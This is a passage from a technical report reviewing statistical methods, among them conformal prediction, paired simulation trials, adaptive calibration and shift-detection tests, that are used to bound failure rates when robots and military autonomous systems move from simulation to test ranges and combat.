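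Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores has a smaller variance than the real scores, Var(Y). When real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must exceed 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, unlimited simulation could reduce the number of real trials by up to 80%. The actual savings in the first two tests were smaller than expected from the variances, partly because a difference can range from −1 to 1, while a score ranges only from 0 to 1.

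A simulator in which the system always succeeds has no effect on the variance, because subtracting a constant leaves the variance unchanged. The system almost always succeeded in FORGE's simulator, so although real trials could correct the simulator's results, using it would hardly reduce the number of real trials needed.

The control variate technique multiplies the simulated scores by a fitted coefficient, which makes weak correlations between simulated and real scores less harmful. In large samples, it reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of them. But Badithela and colleagues point out that one published version has no guarantee in small samples, and in their tests its coverage tended to fall as they added simulations.

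The guarantee also requires the extra simulated scenarios to come from the same distribution as the real ones, but here the extra objects came from a separate online collection. In the test with four starting positions, π0 scored 0.82 on simulated copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. Correcting the second figure gives an estimate of about 0.78, while the average real score was 0.83. With only about 120 real objects, the difference could be due to chance, or the extra objects may have been harder.

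A later study, *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to grasping an E-shaped block. For each of two robot programs, the team ran three sets of 20 paired trials and 1,000 extra simulations. They also ran 300 real trials to establish a reference success rate.

For π0.5, a newer version of π0, the three sets of real trials gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%. The corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%, and the reference was 65%. The correction reduced the standard deviation across the three sets from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6 for π0.5, and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0.

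The team's paired counts do not explain this improvement. For π0.5, simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of 60 pairs. The variance of the difference was therefore about 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes, so the correction should have increased the spread. For π0, the two variances were about equal. The result is based on only three sets per program, so other teams need to repeat it before relying on it.

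### Pairing when failures are rare

The π0 test with three starting positions resembles the case a safety board hopes for, where the real system almost never fails. Real scores then hardly vary, so there is little for the simulator to predict. Most of the variance in the difference between real and simulated scores comes from simulated failures that did not happen in reality, so simulation adds noise.

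The same problem appears in the bound on failures. Every real failure happens in a scenario where the simulation also fails or in one where it succeeds. Therefore

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure and simulated success).

If none of n pairs combines a simulated success with a real failure, the probability of that combination is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. But n real trials without a failure already bound the real failure probability at about 3/n. Pairing adds the simulated failure probability to that bound, so it does not improve it.

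The team might instead concentrate its real trials on scenarios rated dangerous in simulation, but this leaves fewer trials for the scenarios rated safe. If the safe-rated scenarios make up 95% of missions, showing that they add less than one percentage point to the overall failure probability still takes about 284 trials without a failure.

Pairing is also difficult in practice. Engineers must be able to recreate each real scenario in the simulator, which Chen and Weng note may be impossible. In a field exercise, they would also have to reproduce what the opposing soldiers did. Even a good copy may not predict the outcome, since a robot can succeed once and fail the next time from the same start. Badithela's team reduced this problem by averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real one. Engineers also cannot easily check beforehand whether the correlation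 is high enough, because distinguishing two correlations takes several hundred pairs, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*.

### Bounding the simulator's error at each state

If the simulator's error changes smoothly with conditions, tests can also limit how large it could be in untested conditions. Suppose a test on a 10-degree slope shows that a vehicle's simulated speed is wrong by 0.2 metres per second, and the error changes by at most 0.05 metres per second for each degree. The error on an untested 12-degree slope is then at most 0.3 metres per second.

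*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) compares a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator that includes random noise. For a robot in state x (such as its position and heading) that receives command u, the simulation-gap function γ(x, u) is an upper bound on the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state. The bound varies with x and u, so it can be smaller where the model is more accurate.

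1. Choose a grid of states so fine that every possible state is within a small distance r of a grid point.
2. At each grid point, and for each of a finite number of commands, run the simulator repeatedly for one time step and average the results.
3. Fit a simple function, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the measured differences.
4. Add L × r to cover the states between grid points, where L limits how fast the quantities involved can change, and a further margin for sampling error.

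A controller designed for the simple model can then treat γ as a disturbance that might push the robot off course at any moment.

The method needs a limit on the noise variance as well as the smoothness limit L, and the researchers estimate both from data. Smoothness is doubtful where behaviour changes abruptly, for example when a wheel drops off a kerb or a detector loses a target.

In the first experiment, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. It collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs with a controller based on an earlier gap function, which ignored noise, and in none with the new controller. In the second experiment, the new controller kept a pendulum's average motion within set limits that the earlier controller had violated.

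The stated guarantees are 95.95% for the robot and 93.8% for the pendulum, but they apply to the average path. If half the runs hit a wall on the left and half hit a wall on the right, the average path goes safely down the middle. The proof also bounds the sampling error for only one state and command at a time, so the percentages do not automatically apply to a route through many states.

Sangeerth and colleagues compared a model with a simulator and left real data to future work. Their procedure would be hard to repeat with a real vehicle because they ran the simulator 1,000 times for each state and command. Even with only 1,000 states and ten commands, that would be 10 million short trials. A practical version would need far fewer repeats and a stronger smoothness assumption.

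### Auditing a recogniser with a small labelled sample

For perception components, real data might be a few hundred images from a reconnaissance flight that analysts have labeled. Calibrating on these images restores average coverage for similar images, but the errors may be concentrated in unfamiliar conditions, as in the earlier example where a tenth of the targets were camouflaged.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, address this by splitting the labelled sample in two. With the first part, they train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the original classifier is right about a given image. This is an easier task than retraining the classifier. They use the second part for calibration, in one of two ways:

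- They adjust the classifier's probabilities using the audit model's estimate and then calibrate as usual. This guarantees average coverage, even if the audit model is poor.
- They calibrate so that coverage holds separately for images above and below certain levels of estimated reliability, such as 70%.

The team tested both on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One image in ten had severely reduced contrast. The table gives results with 2,000 labelled images and a 90% target. An image is "least reliable" if the classifier was right on at most a third of the 50 images most similar to it.

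| Method | Average set size | Coverage on least reliable images | Set size on those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard calibration | 1.9 | 46% | 3.5 |
| Retrained classifier | 5.6 | 81% | 6.7 |
| Audit, separate reliability levels | 2.7 | 80% | 7.3 |
| Audit, adjusted probabilities | 3.5 | 89% | 8.3 |

Every method had about 90% coverage overall, but the prediction sets from standard calibration left out the true class for more than half of the least reliable images. The audit nearly eliminated this shortfall without making the sets for easy images much larger. A set with eight of the ten classes can at least lead an operator to hold fire, even though it does not identify the object.

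The guarantee for unreliable images depends on how accurately the audit model groups images. Errors lower the guaranteed coverage in a group by up to (1 + α) times the share of all images that are misplaced, divided by the share that belong in that group. If a tenth of images are truly unreliable and the audit model misplaces 2% of all images, the 90% guarantee for the unreliable group drops to 68%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that training a good audit model is difficult with very few labels, especially since calibration also needs some of them.

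### Calibrating on unlabelled images

Real images without labels are much easier to collect than labeled ones. The spacecraft experiment used such images to restyle renderings for calibration. Pseudo-calibration instead uses the real images themselves as the calibration data and treats the classifier's own predictions as the true labels.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, a study partly funded by the US Army Research Office, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) explain why the simplest version gives too little coverage. The predicted class always has the lowest score, so every wrong prediction contributes a score that is too low, which makes the threshold too low. With their score, the prediction sets then contain at most one class, apart from ties, so coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

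They prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − (loss on the original data) − (sensitivity × size of the shift).

The loss counts errors in full and narrowly correct predictions in part. The sensitivity is the most the classifier's margin between classes can change per unit of change in the image. The size of the shift is the average distance images of each class move. With an 80% target, a loss of 0.1 and a shift term of 0.15, the guarantee is 55%. The proof assumes the mix of classes stays the same. A different mix of military and civilian vehicles would reduce the bound further.

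To raise coverage, the researchers replace the predicted label with a random one whenever the classifier is too uncertain. Random labels usually have higher scores, which raises the threshold. They choose the uncertainty cutoff by checking coverage on labelled source data, which in a military project could be simulated images. They prove that coverage is never lower than with the simple version, but not that it reaches the target.

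The table shows some of their results with added image noise and an 80% target. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The numbers in brackets are average set sizes.

| Images and noise level | Calibrated on original images | Simple pseudo-calibration | With random labels | Calibrated with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 52% (0.9) | 49% (0.8) | 91% (3.8) | 80% (2.3) |
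| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |

On CIFAR-10, simple pseudo-calibration did worse than keeping the original threshold. Random labels helped a lot, but coverage still ranged from 53% to 91%, and an engineer without true labels could not tell which result to expect. Like reweighting, the method cannot detect a convincing decoy, because it records the recogniser's confident mistake as a correct answer.

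### From the test range to combat

All these methods support claims about the conditions the real data come from. Badithela and colleagues define their guarantee for a stated distribution of objects and starting positions, and draw the real trials from it at random. For a military system, the real trials usually come from a test range, so there are three distributions: simulation, the range and combat.

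The shift budget ε must now cover the difference between the range and combat. With ε = 0.05 and 299 range trials without a failure, the bound on the failure probability in combat is 1% + 5% = 6%. With 18,400 such trials, it is 5.02%. Once the range bound is small, more range trials barely lower the combat bound, and they cannot confirm that ε is large enough.

Starting from the range may still allow a smaller ε than starting from the simulator, because a range has real sensors, dust and vibration. But range trials still differ from combat, because soldiers playing the enemy follow safety rules and testers use only the decoys they thought of. Repeating a few scenarios in one place would narrow the statistical margin without reducing these differences. A team with 299 trials can learn more from them by listing the terrain, weather, jamming and enemy tactics it expects, then drawing each trial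 at random from that list.

A correction learned on the range may not hold in combat either. In the ground-vehicle example, the real failure rate on the range was 5 percentage points higher than the simulated one. If jamming makes the real vehicle fail more often in combat but has no effect in the simulator, the gap in combat is larger than 5 points, and the corrected estimate of 22% is too low. More paired trials on a range without jamming would make the team more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

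## Correcting and monitoring guarantees during operations

Once a system is in use, its successes and failures are data from the deployment distribution Q, which neither a simulator nor a test range can supply. Engineers can use these data to adjust the threshold, or to detect that the guarantee has failed and switch the system to a safer mode.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) replaces the fixed miscoverage level with a working level that changes after every case.

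1. Start with a working level α₁, usually equal to the target α.
2. For case t, set the threshold from recent scores in the usual way, but with αₜ in place of α.
3. When the truth becomes known, record an error of 1 if it was outside the prediction set and 0 if it was inside.
4. Update the working level: αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − error).

The step size γ controls how fast the level changes. With a target of 10% and the γ of 0.005 used in Gibbs and Candès's experiments, each error lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005, which makes them smaller. These changes cancel out when one case in ten is an error.

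After T outcomes, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

Adding up the updates gives a final level of α₁ + γ(αT − number of errors). The level cannot fall below −γ, because once it is negative the set contains every possible answer, so the next case cannot be an error and the level rises. For the opposite reason, it cannot exceed 1 + γ. Since the level stays within these limits, the number of errors cannot be far from αT.

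This argument doesn't depend on how the cases arise, so it holds for any sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm and watches every update.

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. The table also shows the largest possible number of errors, αT + 21, which follows from the lower limit on the level.

| Outcomes | Bound on the difference from 10% | Largest possible number of errors |
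|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 100 points | 31 |
| 1,000 | 18.1 points | 121 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 1,021 |

After 100 outcomes, the general bound rules nothing out, mainly because it also covers the harmless case of too few errors. The limit on too many errors is tighter, but it still allows 31 errors in 100, three times the target rate.

A larger step size tightens both limits but makes the sets less stable. With γ = 0.05, the number of errors can exceed what the target allows by at most three. But three errors in a row at the start would take the level below zero, and the next seven sets would be useless to an operator because they would contain every possible answer.

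The proof also assumes that a set with every possible answer contains the correct one. The earlier recogniser has no label for decoys, so it meets this assumption only if the engineer adds an "other" label.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of share prices. For the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed level failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed about as close to 90% as could be expected given random variation. They show results for four of the twelve shares they tested, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

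### Errors that cluster

The guarantee covers the average over a long run of cases, not the next engagement. An opponent could exploit this by behaving predictably for a while and then changing tactics. After 200 successes in a row, the working level has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. If the opponent changes tactics at that point, the system can make 45 errors in a row before its prediction sets include every possible answer. The guarantee allows 45 errors in 245 outcomes.

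An algorithm can even meet the long-run coverage target without looking at the data. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that it could alternate between full sets, which contain every possible answer, and empty sets. Repeating a cycle of nine full sets and one empty set gives exactly 90% coverage.

They therefore also measure regret, which compares the total loss from the thresholds an algorithm used with the total loss from the best single threshold in hindsight. The loss in each case is proportional to the gap between the threshold and the true answer's score. With a 90% target, a threshold that is too low produces nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Alternating between full and empty sets leads to high regret.

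Their strongly adaptive method keeps regret low in every window of time, not just over the whole run. It regularly starts new copies of the updating algorithm, each with a limited lifetime, and gives more weight to copies that have recently done well. A copy started after an abrupt change is unaffected by data from before the change. For every window of k outcomes out of T, regret is at most 15D√(k(ln T + 1)), where D is the largest possible score.

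This guarantee is weak for short windows. With T = 10,000, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the window contains more than about 2,800 outcomes. Low regret also does not guarantee coverage. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove approximate coverage within each window only under further assumptions, including that the distribution of scores changes little during the window.

The strongly adaptive method helped most when the underlying model was poor. The team forecast 4,227 daily series with a 90% coverage target and found the 20-step window where each method's coverage was furthest from that target. With the least accurate forecasting model, the average gap in that window was 61 percentage points for ordinary conformal prediction, 40 for an earlier adaptive method and 17 for the strongly adaptive one. With the most accurate model, the gaps were 29, 26 and 24 points. Some of the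 remaining gap is due to chance. Even if each interval independently had exactly a 10% chance of missing the true value, a quarter of 20-step windows would be at least 10 points off.

### Late, missing and false outcomes

All these methods require the correct answer after each decision. In combat, that answer may not be known for hours, if ever. The known answers are also a biased sample, since troops may inspect a vehicle that the system destroyed but not one it let pass.

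A fixed delay in receiving outcomes weakens the guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if each outcome arrives τ steps late, the updates split into τ separate sequences. With τ = 5, the first outcome affects the sixth decision, the sixth affects the eleventh, and so on. Each sequence can have 21 excess errors, so a delay of ten steps allows 210 and raises the general bound after 10,000 outcomes from 1.8 to 18 points.

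The harm a delay does depends on how long conditions last. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio of the delay to the persistence of past errors largely explained performance for one type of series but explained it less well for two others. A ten-minute delay may do little harm if dust hangs in the air all day, but a lot if the enemy changes tactics every few minutes.

A team may also be unable to track the outcomes of all its decisions at once. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies which pending outcomes to track and for how long.

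*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, in which nobody ever learns whether a deployed prediction was right. For each input, the system either outputs a prediction set or passes the input to an expert and learns the answer. It chooses at random which inputs the expert sees, so they are a fair sample of all inputs, and uses the expert's answers to estimate how well every candidate threshold would have done.

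Of T inputs, the expert sees a share of about T^(−1/3), and expected coverage falls short of the target by an amount of the same order. With 100 candidate thresholds, the regret bound implies a shortfall of at most 53 percentage points for 1,000 inputs and 5.3 points for a million. The actual shortfall can be much smaller. The guarantee covers an opponent who fixes the whole sequence of inputs beforehand, but not one who reacts to the system's decisions.

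Reported outcomes can also be wrong, a problem that *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) addresses. Analysts might overlook half of a recogniser's errors, for example because a burnt-out decoy looks like a burnt-out tank. The update rule would then hold the reported error rate at 10% while the true rate was 20%.

### When the system's own choices change the data

A system can also cause distribution shift itself. A surveillance drone that chooses its own viewpoints might select places where its recogniser is uncertain. Its images then become harder to recognise than the calibration images, and each new image affects where the drone looks next.

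*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) calls this feedback covariate shift and corrects it with weights. The weights are easier to find than in ordinary reweighting because the drone's software sets the probability of choosing each place. But they depend on the order of past choices, so calculating them exactly means going through many possible orders. With 32 calibration cases, the fifth choice involves about 52 million combinations. Using only the last two choices reduces this to 1,332.

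In tests where software chose which data to label next, this approximate method, which used the last three choices, kept coverage at its target over 70 choices. Adaptive conformal inference lost coverage because it adjusts only after errors occur. In a protein-design test, the weighted method sometimes gave infinitely wide intervals because the software's choices had moved too far from the calibration data. Limiting how strongly the software could favour certain choices kept the intervals finite.

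The correction requires the relation between input and truth to stay the same. This is a reasonable assumption for a drone photographing parked vehicles, since photographing a vehicle does not change its type, but not for a planner whose movements change how other drivers behave.

### When other agents react

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies this problem with simulated vehicles that predict and avoid each other. An engineer first records encounters in which the planner assumes its predictions are exact, then calibrates a safety margin on the prediction errors. Once the planner uses the margin, it takes wider or slower routes, other vehicles respond, and the recorded errors no longer represent the errors in the new encounters.

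The remedy is to repeat the calibration. In each round, the planner drives with the current margin, the engineer records 250 new encounters, and the margin moves most of the way towards the newly calibrated value. The process stops when the margin hardly changes, and this took four rounds. A second version also retrains the prediction model in every round.

| Result | Calibrated once | Repeated calibration | Repeated calibration and retraining |
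|---|---|---|---|
| **Two vehicles, 15% target** | | | |
| Position outside the predicted region | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Collisions | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Reached the goal without a collision | 90.5% | 96.5% | 97% |
| **Three vehicles, 10% target** | | | |
| Position outside the predicted region | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Collisions | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Reached the goal without a collision | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97% |

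With two vehicles, a single calibration made the planner so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles, all of which used safety margins, the regions missed four times as often as intended. So an engineer who knows only that other vehicles will react cannot tell whether the margin will be too large or too small.

Binny and Dixit prove that the margin settles if the reactions are mild enough that a change in the margin always causes a smaller change in the next one. For example, if each round needs a margin of 1 metre plus half the previous margin, the margins starting from zero are 1, 1.5 and 1.75 metres, and they approach 2. If each round instead needs 1 metre plus 1.2 times the previous margin, they are 1, 2.2 and 3.64 metres, and they grow without limit. In Binny and Dixit's three-vehicle test without retraining, the margins began to change again over additional rounds.

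*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that convergence also gives no guarantee for encounters that happen before it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with this by enlarging the margin at each update, using a limit on how strongly others can react. If moving the planned route by a metre changes another vehicle's path by at most half a metre, the planner can add half a metre to the margin in advance.

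Neither approach works well against a real enemy. The vehicles in Binny and Dixit's tests were all trying to avoid collisions, and an army cannot record 250 encounters with an enemy before the enemy changes tactics. A small change of route may also have a large effect, such as bringing the vehicle within range of an ambush.

### Testing for a shift

Engineers can monitor for a shift instead of correcting for it, and take the system out of use when one appears. A conformal test martingale detects shifts by betting against exchangeability, much as the method in the previous section used bets to rule out candidate failure rates.

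For each new case, the test computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of scores that are at least as high as the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A gambler who expects high scores can multiply their wealth by 1.5 − p after each case, which gains nothing on average if there is no shift. If each new score is higher than 95% of the calibration scores, wealth grows by at least 45% per case and passes 100 times its starting value after 13 cases. Without a shift, the probability that wealth reaches that level is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

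Real shifts are usually less obvious. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the relation between inputs and true outcomes in three datasets. With the false-alarm probability set at 1%, their tests raised an alarm after an average of 115 to 192 cases, compared with 475 to 813 for tracking coverage errors directly. If the true outcome became known for only one engagement in ten, even the faster tests would need more than a thousand engagements on average.

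A test can raise an alarm even when coverage has not fallen. In one experiment, inputs shifted towards easier cases and coverage rose, yet the standard test still raised an alarm. Prinster and colleagues avoid many such alarms by reweighting the calibration cases, so their test responds only to shifts that the weights cannot correct.

A second test checks the inputs alone. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to correct. If only the test on scores raises one, the relation between inputs and true outcomes has probably changed. The input test needs no labels, so it would work even when outcomes are unknown, but like reweighting, it can miss convincing decoys.

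### An alarm for unusual pedestrians

A test that needs a hundred cases is too slow to prevent a collision. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes an alarm that evaluates each moment separately, without waiting for outcomes. Ten small neural networks predict where a pedestrian will step next. Their predictions tend to differ more when the pedestrian behaves unlike those in the training data, so the alarm uses the spread of the predictions as its score. The threshold is the 97th smallest score from 100 calibration cases, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

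When the alarm goes off, the simulated car stops using the predictions and plans around every place the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 metres per second. This fallback is safe only if no pedestrian moves faster than that. It is also so cautious that a car that always used it avoided every collision but never reached its goal.

In the hardest test, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car. The car with the alarm avoided every collision, but the car that always relied on the predictions did not. Adding a conformal margin to the predictions did not prevent collisions either, because the team had calibrated the margin on ordinary pedestrians. With ordinary pedestrians, the car with the alarm got past them in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the car that always relied on the predictions.

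The alarm went off in 12 of 270 checks on ordinary behaviour (4.4%), close to the calibrated rate. It failed to go off in 20 of 230 checks on the running pedestrian (8.7%). All these misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian turned, so the alarm was roughly half a second late.

Contreras and colleagues state that conformal prediction guarantees only the false-alarm rate. The 8.7% figure was measured for one kind of unusual behaviour, and no theorem bounds the corresponding rate for any other kind. An alarm that goes off at random 4% of the time has the same false-alarm rate but misses 96% of shifts.

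A safety board cannot use an alarm's false-alarm rate alone to justify a smaller shift budget. Suppose 5% of engagements differ from the simulated ones. If the alarm misses 8.7% of these and the fallback is always safe, only about 0.4% of all engagements remain unprotected. If the enemy behaves in a way on which the networks agree, the alarm misses all of them, and 5% remain unprotected. The calibrated false-alarm rate could be 4% in either case.

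The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. The team applied the same idea to a larger prediction model and recorded street traffic, and again calibrated the alarm to go off falsely at about 4% of individual moments. They then counted a pedestrian's whole path as unusual if the alarm went off at any moment. The alarm went off on 869 of 6,230 ordinary paths (13.9%) and missed 19 of 230 altered ones.

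### Limiting missed warnings in flight tests

Engineers can limit the miss rate instead if they know what they want to detect and can produce examples of it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Stanford and the US Air Force, does this for test pilots flying aircraft whose exact handling is still unknown. The monitor has to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

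1. Simulate a rudder manoeuvre many times, each time with different aircraft parameters, until 50 runs have become unsafe.
2. Fit a model that predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from its last three states.
3. Score each predicted state by whether it is closer to those that preceded unsafe moments or to those from safe runs. A low score means danger.
4. Set the alarm threshold from the scores of the 50 unsafe runs. For a miss rate of at most 10%, this is the 46th smallest.

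Calibrating on unsafe runs instead guarantees a limit on missed warnings but not on false alarms, so a monitor that always sounded the alarm would satisfy the guarantee. In tests on new simulated flights, the miss rate stayed below the chosen limit, and the monitor raised no alarm on most safe flights. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

No real aircraft flew in the study. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft's parameters are one more draw from the simulated range, so it covers only the kinds of danger that the simulator produces. Suppose ice on the wings, which the simulator leaves out, causes half of all real unsafe flights. If the monitor misses 80% of those flights and 10% of the other unsafe ones, its overall miss rate is 45%.
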